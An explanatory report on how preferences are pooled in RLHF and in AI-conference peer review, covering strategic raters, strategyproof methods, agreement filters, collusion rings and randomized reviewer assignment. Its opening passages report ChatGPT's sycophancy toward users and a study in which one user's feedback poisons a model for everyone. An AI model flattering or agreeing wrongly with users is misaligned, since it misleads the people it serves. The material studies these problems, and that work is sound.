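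Limiting the influence of ratings would not have removed sycophancy completely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored in April was also too sycophantic, although it predated the new thumbs signal. (OpenAI's first statement suggests that the company already used such ratings in some form.) *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning to follow instructions from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The open models did not learn from ChatGPT's thumbs data, so OpenAI's diagnosis may still be right for the April update.

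Developers can also introduce the problem without a crowd. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose marking instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The small model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

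## Strategic raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The ChatGPT users who rewarded flattery in April 2025 were reporting what they really liked. Raters can also misreport their preferences to steer a model, and researchers have designed versions of RLHF that reduce what a rater gains by doing so. As a simpler defence, developers choose raters selectively and discard answers that don't match other people's, although answers from people with minority views or rare expertise often don't match either.

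### From hiring to a reward signal

A developer must first decide whose preferences to collect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the choices: how many raters to hire, what qualifications to require, whether to make the group representative of the population, and whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. Developers make these choices very differently and often don't explain why in their technical reports.

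An early experiment in 2017 needed only about five hours of human comparisons. Developers now use several kinds of rater, including paid contractors, specialists and, as at OpenAI, users of the finished product. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used six experts to grade role-play answers, and *Omni-Reward* (2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models, used a small group of PhD students.

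A developer can screen applicants by testing them on examples that experts have already labelled. Suppose the test has 20 pairs of answers and the pass mark is 16. Someone who agrees with the experts 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of passing, and someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance. An applicant who agrees 75% of the time has about a 41% chance, whether the disagreements come from carelessness or from different values. The test also can't exclude a person who answers it honestly and misreports later. A developer can hide more expert-labelled pairs in the ordinary work, but a rater who misreports on only one subject may rarely see a hidden pair on that subject.

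Several people may label the same pair and disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers currently train reward models to predict the majority's choice, and remove pairs with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight. *Omni-Reward* removed 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach a consensus.

The usual next step is to pool the remaining labels and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model, without recording who gave which label. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this behaves like the Borda count, so RLHF shares some of Arena's weaknesses, including sensitivity to near-copies of the same answer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses how a reward model that is a weighted sum of an answer's features can score answer B above answer A even though every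 rater prefers A, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

Pooling ratings also relies on honest raters to dilute the influence of a dishonest one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback can change a model's behaviour for everyone. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share of the data, which supports a fixed cap on how many ratings count from each person. Such a cap would discard some ratings from the most active honest users, and it would work only as well as the developer's defences against fake accounts.

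### Five raters and one setting

Suppose five raters decide how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, and their ideal settings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the developer takes the mean, the result is 4. But if the fifth rater reports 40 instead of 10, the mean rises to 10, which is that rater's ideal setting.

The median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the fifth rater reports any number above 3. Reporting a number below 3 could only move the setting further from what they want, so they have no reason to lie.

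However, the median doesn't depend on how much the fifth rater cares. If all five raters mind each step away from their ideal equally, 3 is the best setting. The distances add up to 11, compared with 12 at a setting of 4 and 30 at a setting of 10. But suppose the fifth rater is blind, needs detailed descriptions of images, and minds each step ten times as much as the others do. Counting that rater's distance ten times, the total is 74 at a setting of 3 and 30 at a setting of 10. The developer can't just take the fifth rater's word for this, because somebody with a mild preference could make the same claim.

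Limiting the scale to 0–10 would stop the fifth rater from exaggerating, but not the others. If all five try to pull the mean towards their own ideal, they can end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and none of them can then gain by changing their report. The mean happens to be 4 again, but the developer now sees two opposing camps, although the raters' actual opinions are spread out.

To reach exactly 10, the fifth rater had to know what the others would report. A report of 100 would have produced a mean of 22. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters behave strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers. A contractor paid per comparison usually lacks that knowledge and has little reason to care about the result. Strategic rating is more likely from users who want to change a product, or from a contractor who has a second employer.

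### Pretending to have different tastes

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for a whole model. It describes each answer by a list of numbers called features, such as level of detail or politeness. Each rater has a weight for every feature, and the weighted sum is the rater's reward from the answer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they sometimes choose the answer they like less. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and votes as if it were real. The developer collects all the votes before training and wants the model that gives the raters the highest average reward.

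One existing method estimates each rater's weights and then looks for the model with the highest average reward. An example from the paper shows how a rater can exploit it. Suppose rater 1 cares only about technical detail and rater 2 only about plain language. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for plain language.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
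| Rater 1's real reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's real reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward that rater 1 pretends to get | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average that the method then calculates | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the method chooses A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike plain language as much as they like detail, the method chooses B. Rater 1's real reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

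Methods that protect minorities are also vulnerable to strategic raters. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the model that is best for the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2 now cares equally about both features, and so gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. With honest reports, these are the lowest values any rater gets from each model, so the method chooses A. If rater 1 again pretends to dislike plain language, A seems to give rater 1 nothing, so the method chooses B.

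A single rater can do far more damage when the method lets them claim very strong preferences. Suppose ten raters each get a reward of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Answer B also rhymes, but none of the raters value rhyme. If the eleventh rater pretends to value it enough to make B worth 10.1 to them, the method chooses B because its reported total is 10.1 and A's is 10. The real total reward falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in this way.

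The attack works only if one rater's claimed preference can outweigh ten real ones. In pairwise votes, people show a strong preference by choosing the same way almost every time, so a rater can exaggerate by being very consistent. Putting everyone's weights on the same scale would stop the attack in this example, but it would also discard information about how much more some people care than others.

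### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k raters at most 1/k of the total reward they would get from the best model. That limit is a fifth with five raters and a hundredth with a hundred raters.

For example, suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others. All five have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total value of 4.95, while each favourite has a total value of 1.

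The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as an answer and each voter's ranking as a rater's set of weights. A strategyproof training method would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship, and a dictator would choose their own favourite over the shared second choice.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because none of the five would choose the compromise. A version of the theorem for rules that use chance allows one other possibility, a vote between two candidates fixed in advance. But when there are many possible answers, those two are unlikely to include the compromise.

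A loss this large occurs only when raters' favourite answers are worthless to everybody else. Real raters often agree about which answer is clearly better, so the theorem doesn't predict what a typical group would lose. It does rule out any method that is strategyproof, makes no assumptions about the available answers and always comes close to the best result.

### Taking the median of each feature

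Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that a model can adjust each feature independently. In the previous example, raters had to choose between whole answers. Under this assumption, they can choose the level of detail without affecting politeness, and taking the median works for each feature as it did for the single setting.

Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded votes most likely. The algorithm has five steps:

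1. Estimate each rater's weights from that person's votes alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Consider every combination of weights within these margins, and take the median for each feature. This gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every possible model by the lowest reward it would get under any of those medians.
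5. Choose the model with the highest of these worst-case scores.

Suppose five raters' weights for detail are −3, −1, −0.5, 2 and 9. The average is 1.3, so a method that maximized average reward would make answers as detailed as possible. The median is −0.5, so an algorithm that used the median should make answers as brief as possible. Neither of the two raters who want more detail can change that by exaggerating.

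If each estimate has a margin of error of 1, however, the median could be anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5. The worst-case rule leaves detail at a neutral level, because moving it either way might be a mistake. If the raters make 16 times as many comparisons, the margin falls to about 0.25. The median must then lie between −0.75 and −0.25, so the algorithm chooses brief answers.

These estimation errors are the reason why the method is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, the most that a rater can gain by lying is

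C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is a constant, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal less about the possible models. Making four times as many comparisons therefore halves the possible gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that if raters have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it can exaggerate the strength of a preference but never reverse its direction. Such exaggeration doesn't worsen their guarantee for the average reward.

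That guarantee includes two losses. The first comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows in proportion to k/√n. To keep the second loss constant while going from 10 raters to 100, a developer would need 100 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 1,000 times as many in total. This calculation uses an upper bound, so the real requirement may be lower, but it suggests that the method suits a small group of regular raters better than millions of users who each make one or two comparisons.

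The first loss disappears only if the median approaches the average, as it does when opinions are spread evenly around a centre. In the example with weights of −3, −1, −0.5, 2 and 9, adding thousands of raters in the same proportions would leave the median negative and the average positive. The algorithm would keep choosing brief answers, even though more detailed answers would give the group a higher average reward.

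Features are also rarely independent in practice. For example, more detailed answers are usually longer. The guarantee covers one strategic rater at a time, and a coordinated group of more than half the raters could control every median.

### Charging raters for their influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, impose costs on raters to encourage honesty. Each rater gives every answer a probability, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, instead of choosing one. Park and colleagues assume that raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own but also to avoid costs. They design the costs so that each rater does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

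A standard scheme from auction theory charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose five raters want settings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and each loses, in cents, the square of their distance from the chosen setting. Without the fifth rater, the mean would be 2.5 and the other four would lose 5 cents in total.

| Fifth rater's report | Setting | Others' loss | Charge to fifth rater | Fifth rater's own loss | Charge plus own loss |
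|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 4 | 14 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 40 | 10 | 230 | 225 | 0 | 225 |

The lie still moves the setting to 10, but it now costs the fifth rater five times as much as honesty.

Unlike the median, the scheme can account for how much people care. If the fifth rater loses ten times as much per squared step and reports this truthfully, the best setting for the group is about 7.9 and the charge is about 115 cents. Someone with a mild preference would not find it worth paying that much.

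But willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A low-paid contractor may keep quiet about something important to save a dollar, while a company that wants its products recommended would pay much more. Developers normally pay raters, so the charge would probably have to come out of a bonus.

Other payment schemes deal mainly with careless raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a bonus for raters whose average agreement over many items passes a threshold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods, known as peer prediction, that can reward truthful opinions when nobody knows the right answer by scoring each person's reports against other people's.

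When peer prediction pays a bonus for reaching a threshold score, honest raters might have the highest average score and yet be less likely than others to earn the bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stronger standard, under which honesty must give a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. The paper finds that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and introduces one that does when there are only two possible reports. These bonuses give a lazy rater a reason to read the answers, but a rater who wants to change the model can still give up the bonus to do so.

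### Answering as a randomly chosen rater would

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer already has an estimate of each rater's preferences and examines how to combine them. One strategyproof method picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that person would prefer. With the five raters, the level of detail would average 4, and one answer in five would have the fifth rater's setting of 10. If the fifth rater reported 40, those answers would have a setting of 40, which that rater would like less than 10.

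Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match the ones people ask later. Under these conditions, the model behaves on average as if it picked a random rater for each question.

This appears to conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues because they tested different methods, which estimate how strongly each person feels and then look for the single best model. In the pooled case, a vote shows only which answer a rater prefers, and the model gives different answers in roughly the same proportions as the votes. If further training pushed the model towards the highest-scoring answer every time, its answers would no longer match those proportions, and the pooled result would no longer apply.

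Choosing a random rater also ignores how much people care. The resulting loss has no upper limit in the worst case, when a few people feel very strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how often this matters by estimating real people's preferences in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Choosing at random lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit in each dataset because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

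Averages can hide individual losses. Some of the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data would have been worse off than with a model that chose between answers at random, whether the developer used the random-rater method, pooled RLHF or the model with the highest total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also describe a method that guarantees everyone a minimum benefit by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, which reduces the average benefit. MaxMin-RLHF uses a similar principle and gives raters a reason to exaggerate the harm they suffer, so this method could too.

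### When disagreement looks like error

Most of these methods require knowing which person cast each vote. Filtering by agreement is easier and removes careless raters and some manipulators, but it can also remove raters who are right.

Suppose 5 of 100 raters are pharmacists, and only they notice that the more popular of two answers recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. If three randomly chosen raters label the pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the pharmacists' view wins only about 0.6% of the time. Pooling all 100 votes would record that 5% objected, but the dangerous answer would still score higher. If the pharmacists correctly disagree with the majority on 30% of all comparisons, a filter that requires raters to agree with the majority at least 80% of the time would remove them.

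A whole group of experts could fail such a test. In the earlier example of machine-written summaries, the experts' average scores were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers', so a filter based on agreement with the crowd would probably have rejected the experts. Screening against expert labels would have favoured the experts, but also any mistakes they shared.

Honest raters may also change their behaviour when their pay depends on agreement. A pharmacist who knows about the cut-off can keep the job by choosing the answer that most people will like. The developer would then see more agreement without learning that anyone had objected, as happens when Community Notes contributors rate cautiously.

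To measure how much the choice of raters can matter, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets of human feedback for people who gave inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so these raters' errors had not simply cancelled out.

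Ghafouri and colleagues favour consistency checks because many raters have no settled opinion on the values they are judging. A rater with an unusual but stable view can pass a consistency check and still fail an agreement filter. But a consistency check can also remove useful information, since a rater who prefers an answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. It also fails to detect raters who consistently understand the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

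*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides evidence in favour of agreement filters too. Its filter keeps a label if two reward models agree with it and reverses the label if they don't. Human checkers generally supported its decisions, including the reversals, so it seems to have corrected many real errors. The result depends on the quality of the reward models. With weaker ones, the checkers agreed with 69–72% of the filter's decisions to keep a label but only 57–61% of its reversals, so they would have kept about two in five of the labels it reversed.

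Even high agreement with the checkers wouldn't show whether a filter erases minority views. If the checkers come from the majority, they will also approve when the filter reverses a minority's honest preference.

### Filters that keep some disagreement

A developer can restrict a filter to mistakes that don't depend on anyone's values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* removes only logical contradictions, such as a label that prefers answer A to answer B but gives B the higher grade. If two raters prefer A, and one grades B "normal" and the other "bad", the method keeps both labels. This preserves more honest information than an agreement filter, but a strategic rater can easily avoid contradictions.

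*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between AI models to judge how attentive each user is, then filters or weights that user's votes. This helps when a developer knows nothing else about its users. But someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter answers might look inattentive.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) filters for disagreement instead of agreement. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps the minority's labels that disagree with a general reward model and discards those that agree, since the general model has already learned the shared preferences. This leaves about a third to a half of the data, and the paper reports a data efficiency of 170–280%.

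This filter concentrates errors as well as real differences. Suppose a minority gives 1,000 labels, disagrees with the general model on 300 of the pairs, and makes mistakes 10% of the time. The filter keeps 270 correct labels on the disputed pairs and 70 mistakes on the other 700, so mistakes rise from 10% of the labels to about 21%. A group trying to manipulate the model would benefit even more, because the filter would keep the false labels that an agreement filter would remove. The developer therefore needs other evidence that the raters are careful and really belong to the minority, such as consistency checks or careful recruitment.

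## Peer review at AI conferences

An AI developer can hire raters with no stake in the result, but reviewers at AI conferences often have competing papers of their own. The reviewers are the crowd, and a much smaller group of chairs acts as the editors. Some conferences limit the chance of assigning a reviewer to any particular paper, and chairs can overrule the reviewers' scores.

### From submission to decision

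NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs.

Before reviewing begins, reviewers bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review. Software then gives each pair of reviewer and paper a match score based on the bids, how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own publications, and sometimes the subject areas that authors and reviewers have chosen. It usually looks for the assignment with the highest total score.

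Each paper typically gets three or four reviewers, who score it, read the authors' reply and discuss it. An area chair, who handles about 13 papers at NeurIPS, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare decisions across several area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the conference, make the final decisions.

Each paper gets so few scores that one reviewer has far more influence than one voter on Arena. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled decisions at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, by accepting the papers with the highest average scores. If one randomly chosen reviewer had moved their score by one step, the decision would have changed for about 30% of papers.

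### Friends, rivals and collusion rings

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of dishonest reviewer. Some try to be assigned a friend's paper so they can praise it, perhaps in return for a favour at another conference. Investigators found a group doing this at a computer science conference, where committee members and authors had bid on and pushed for each other's papers. Other reviewers try to be assigned a paper they dislike so they can get it rejected, which researchers call torpedo reviewing. The target may be a rival's work or a new line of research that two or three people object to. If the same few people are assigned the papers every year, they can hold back a whole field.

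One harsh score can decide whether a paper is accepted. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) looked at papers with one score at least two points below all the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the reviewer who gave the low score later raised it, and 19% when they didn't. Many of the low scores may have been deserved, so the gap doesn't measure the damage that dishonest reviewers do.

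Jecmen and colleagues used data from ICLR 2018 to simulate one dishonest reviewer. Under the usual assignment method, the reviewer whose publications were the eighth-closest match to a paper was never assigned it without bidding, but could guarantee the assignment by bidding strategically. With strategic bidding, even the hundredth-closest match had a better than 25% chance of getting the paper.

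Conferences have trouble detecting collusion from bids, because honest specialists also bid on papers in their own field. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. In one set, colluders who escaped detection were assigned up to 30% of the papers written by other members of their ring. *CABAL* (2026) simulated rings of reviewers with shared expertise and concluded that positive bids, even mutual ones, are not sufficient evidence of collusion.

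Collusion is also hard to detect from review scores. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes algorithms that test whether a suspicious group has changed the outcome, but they need an honest majority, and searching a large conference for unknown rings takes too much computation. Researchers also have no confirmed list of colluders, so they test such methods by adding simulated collusion to real data.

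### A limit on the chance of getting a paper

Jecmen and colleagues' method limits what dishonest reviewers can achieve, and it doesn't require identifying them. The program chairs choose a cap on the probability that any reviewer is assigned a particular paper, and the cap applies however the reviewer bids.

Let S be the match score of reviewer r and paper p, and let F be the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The software chooses the probabilities that make the expected total match as large as possible:

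maximize Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), summed over all pairs,

subject to three conditions:

- F(r, p) is between 0 and the limit Q for every pair.
- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take.

A second step draws an assignment according to these probabilities and gives every paper the right number of reviewers. Chairs can also lower the maximum probability for a particular reviewer and paper, for example if the reviewer and the author have worked together.

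Suppose two papers need one reviewer each, and two reviewers can each take one paper. Reviewer A has a match score of 1.0 with the first paper and 0.8 with the second, and reviewer B has the reverse. The usual method gives each reviewer their better match, for an average score of 1.0. If each reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper is limited to 50%, the software in effect tosses a coin to decide whether both reviewers get their better match or both get their weaker one, so the score averages 0.9. If the weaker matches scored 0.2, the same limit would reduce the average to 0.6.

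How much the limit lowers the total therefore depends on how good the second-choice reviewers are. On the ICLR 2018 data, Jecmen and colleagues report that a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the best possible total. That conference needed 2,733 reviews, three for each of its 911 papers, and its 2,435 reviewers could have written 14,610 at six each. With so much spare capacity, most papers could have had their three closest matches under the usual method. The limit would then give each of a paper's six closest matches a 50% chance of getting one of the three places. If so, a total of 90.8% implies that the fourth to sixth matches score about 82% as much as the first three on average, close to the 0.8 in the example.

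A conference with fewer spare reviewers may lose more. ICLR 2018 had 2.7 reviewers per paper in this dataset, while NeurIPS 2025 had slightly less than one.

### One reviewer or a whole ring

In the simulation, the limit kept the dishonest reviewer's chance of getting the paper they wanted at or below 50%. The limit helps most against reviewers who could otherwise be sure of getting a particular paper. For example, such a reviewer's chance of getting a hated rival's paper at three conferences in a row would fall from 100% to 12.5%. Two reviewers would also have less reason to agree to praise each other's papers, because both would get the promised paper only about a quarter of the time if the draws were independent.

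But this limit applies to each person separately. If six members of a ring each have a 50% chance of being assigned the same paper, they will fill three of its reviewer places on average, and the paper may have only three. Fake reviewer accounts have the same effect.

Jecmen and colleagues therefore add a limit that prevents two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, from getting the same paper. When they divided the ICLR 2018 reviewers randomly into groups of 15, the added limit didn't reduce the total match any further. But it would not stop a ring whose members work at different universities. Chairs could set a separate limit for every suspicious pair of reviewers, but Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs is computationally intractable in general.

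The limits also don't affect what reviewers write once they are assigned a paper. They apply to honest and dishonest experts alike, so under a 50% limit a paper will go without its best-qualified reviewer at least half the time.

### Using the lottery to measure review quality

The match score is only a guess at who will write a good review. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used the random assignments to estimate how the limit affects review quality. Their data came from a 2021 workshop on privacy, with 95 papers and a limit of 50%, and from one stage of the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with 8,450 papers and a limit of 52%.

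Their method reweights the reviews that the lottery happened to produce. Suppose a pair had a 50% chance under the real rules but would be certain under a rule without randomness. If the lottery did choose that pair, its review counts twice in the estimate for the other rule, to stand in for the times when the lottery would have missed it. In general,

weight = probability under the alternative rule / probability under the real rule.

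This doesn't work for pairs that the real lottery could never have chosen. For those, Saveski and colleagues calculated a range of possible results, assuming, for example, that similar pairs produce reviews of similar quality.

Randomness reduced quality very little. At the workshop, raising the limit barely changed reviewers' average expertise. At AAAI, limits of 60% or more would have produced slightly higher expertise. The 9% loss in match scores on the ICLR 2018 data may therefore overstate the harm, because the second-choice reviewer often knows the subject about as well as the first.

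However, the study measured quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise or confidence. A confident reviewer can still write a poor review, and a colluder has an incentive to claim expertise. The study also doesn't show how much cheating the limit prevented. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this at a real conference without knowing who was cheating.

### Which conferences randomise

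OpenReview, the website many AI conferences use for reviewing, has offered the limit since 2021. Saveski and colleagues report that AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. Xu, Fang and colleagues, who explained the new assignment method at NeurIPS 2024, say the site's default method has no randomness.

NeurIPS used a variant called Perturbed Maximization in 2024 and 2025. The method, proposed by Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), rewards the software for spreading a paper's places over several good reviewers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, give the formula that NeurIPS used, in which a probability x counts as

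x − 0.1x².

The last few percentage points of a reviewer's probability are thus worth less than the first few. In the two-paper example, the formula would give each reviewer their better match every time, because the difference in scores outweighs the reward for spreading. If the weaker matches scored 0.95 instead of 0.8, it would do so about 62% of the time. The formula alone protects a paper only when other reviewers have similar scores. If a dishonest bid raises one reviewer's score far above the rest, the conference also needs a fixed limit.

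Cui and colleagues compared several methods on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers. They counted the pairs of reviewers who had bid on and received each other's papers, and the pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper.

| Method | Best total match kept | Pairs reviewing each other | Co-authors on the same paper | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 86 | 163 | 10 minutes |
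| 90% limit | 99.9% | 86 | 172 | 10 minutes |
| Perturbed Maximization with a 90% limit | 98.0% | 117 | 150 | 29 minutes |
| Strict rules from AAAI 2021 | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 hours |
| Cui and colleagues' method | 97.4% | 1 | 21 | 18 minutes |

A 90% limit alone did not reduce mutual reviewing. The proposed method adds penalties for the patterns that chairs want to avoid, and it nearly eliminated mutual reviewing while lowering the total match by 2.6%. The artificial conference contained no colluders, so all 86 original pairs of mutual reviewers were innocent. At a real conference, such a penalty would sometimes prevent two specialists from reviewing each other's work even though they were the best judges of it.

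Conferences can also give bids less weight. NeurIPS did so in 2025 because of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts. Its program chairs thought relying more on automatic matching had probably introduced other kinds of noise and given them more work, but considered this worthwhile. Saveski and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of expertise may be small, since reviewers at the workshop would have been more expert if text similarity had made up 75–90% of the weight instead of half. But *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) found that colluders can manipulate text matching too. The conference platform has since added safeguards, which at least one major AI conference has used.

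### Two committees, one paper

Even without cheating, the choice of reviewers strongly affects the result. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review about 10% of its papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
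| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same set of papers. One accepted 206 and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. If NeurIPS had repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The committees agreed more on what to reject, partly because they rejected most papers.

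Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the conference asked chairs about papers on which the committees had disagreed, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the chairs who ran the 2014 experiment, revisits that year's data. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite its estimate that subjective opinion accounts for about half of the variation in recommendations.

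Each committee in 2021 had its own area chair and senior area chair, so the experiment measured the noise that remained after these chairs had done their work. Discussion barely helped, as the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before it and 0.586 after. For 24 papers, the reviewers on each committee were unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions, so agreement among a paper's reviewers doesn't show that other reviewers would agree with them.

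Reviewers' scores may since have become less informative. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round scores at ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 for the 2027 conference. They defined a paper's quality as what its reviewers' opinions have in common. In a simulation that accepted the top 32% of papers by average score, the chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth by quality rose from 13% to 25%. When they repeated the simulated 2027 conference with new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again.

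Most of the decline in 2027 came from having fewer reviews per paper and a scale with only four levels. In the simulation, 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the cut-off. The model chose among them at random, but at a real conference the chairs usually decide. They would therefore have great influence even if they never overruled a clear verdict.

### When chairs overrule reviewers

NeurIPS chairs do overrule reviewers' clear verdicts. In 2025, many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers had disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. Other area chairs found serious problems that reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers as a result. There was no time for authors to answer objections that area chairs raised after the normal reply period, so a mistaken objection could get a good paper rejected.

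The program chairs also had reason to distrust rising scores. They noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end a long argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. This resembles strategic voting, except that the reviewer wants to be left alone rather than to change the result. An area chair can recover the reviewer's real opinion from the private comments, which a formula that averages the scores doesn't use.

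Area chairs vary in how often they intervene. Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 former ICLR area chairs in 2023 for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). Some actively championed promising papers, while others saw themselves as judges and deferred to the reviewers' consensus. The fate of a paper with mixed reviews could therefore depend on which chair handled it.

Papers with the same scores also fare differently from one research area to another. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared papers with an average score of about 5 in 2026. Their acceptance rates differed by about 15 percentage points between an area near the top of the range and one near the bottom. The areas with the lowest acceptance rates had lower scores and also did worse at equal scores, which is the opposite of what we would expect if chairs were using their discretion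 to correct for harsh reviewers. The study acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because it grouped the areas by their acceptance rates.

Chairs may also be influenced by who wrote a paper. Reviewing at ICLR is anonymous, but authors may post a paper online under their own names before the decision. Among papers with equal scores, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found a gap in acceptance rates linked to the authors' prestige. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points when none did. This is consistent with chairs being swayed by names, but doesn't establish that they are.

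### The leak at ICLR 2026

On 27 November 2025, while reviewers and authors were still discussing papers for ICLR 2026, the organisers learned that a bug in OpenReview had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR reported that people had collected and circulated details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the total. One person posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

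Randomised assignment keeps people from using published match scores to work out who reviewed a paper, but it could not have prevented this leak, which revealed the reviewers' names.

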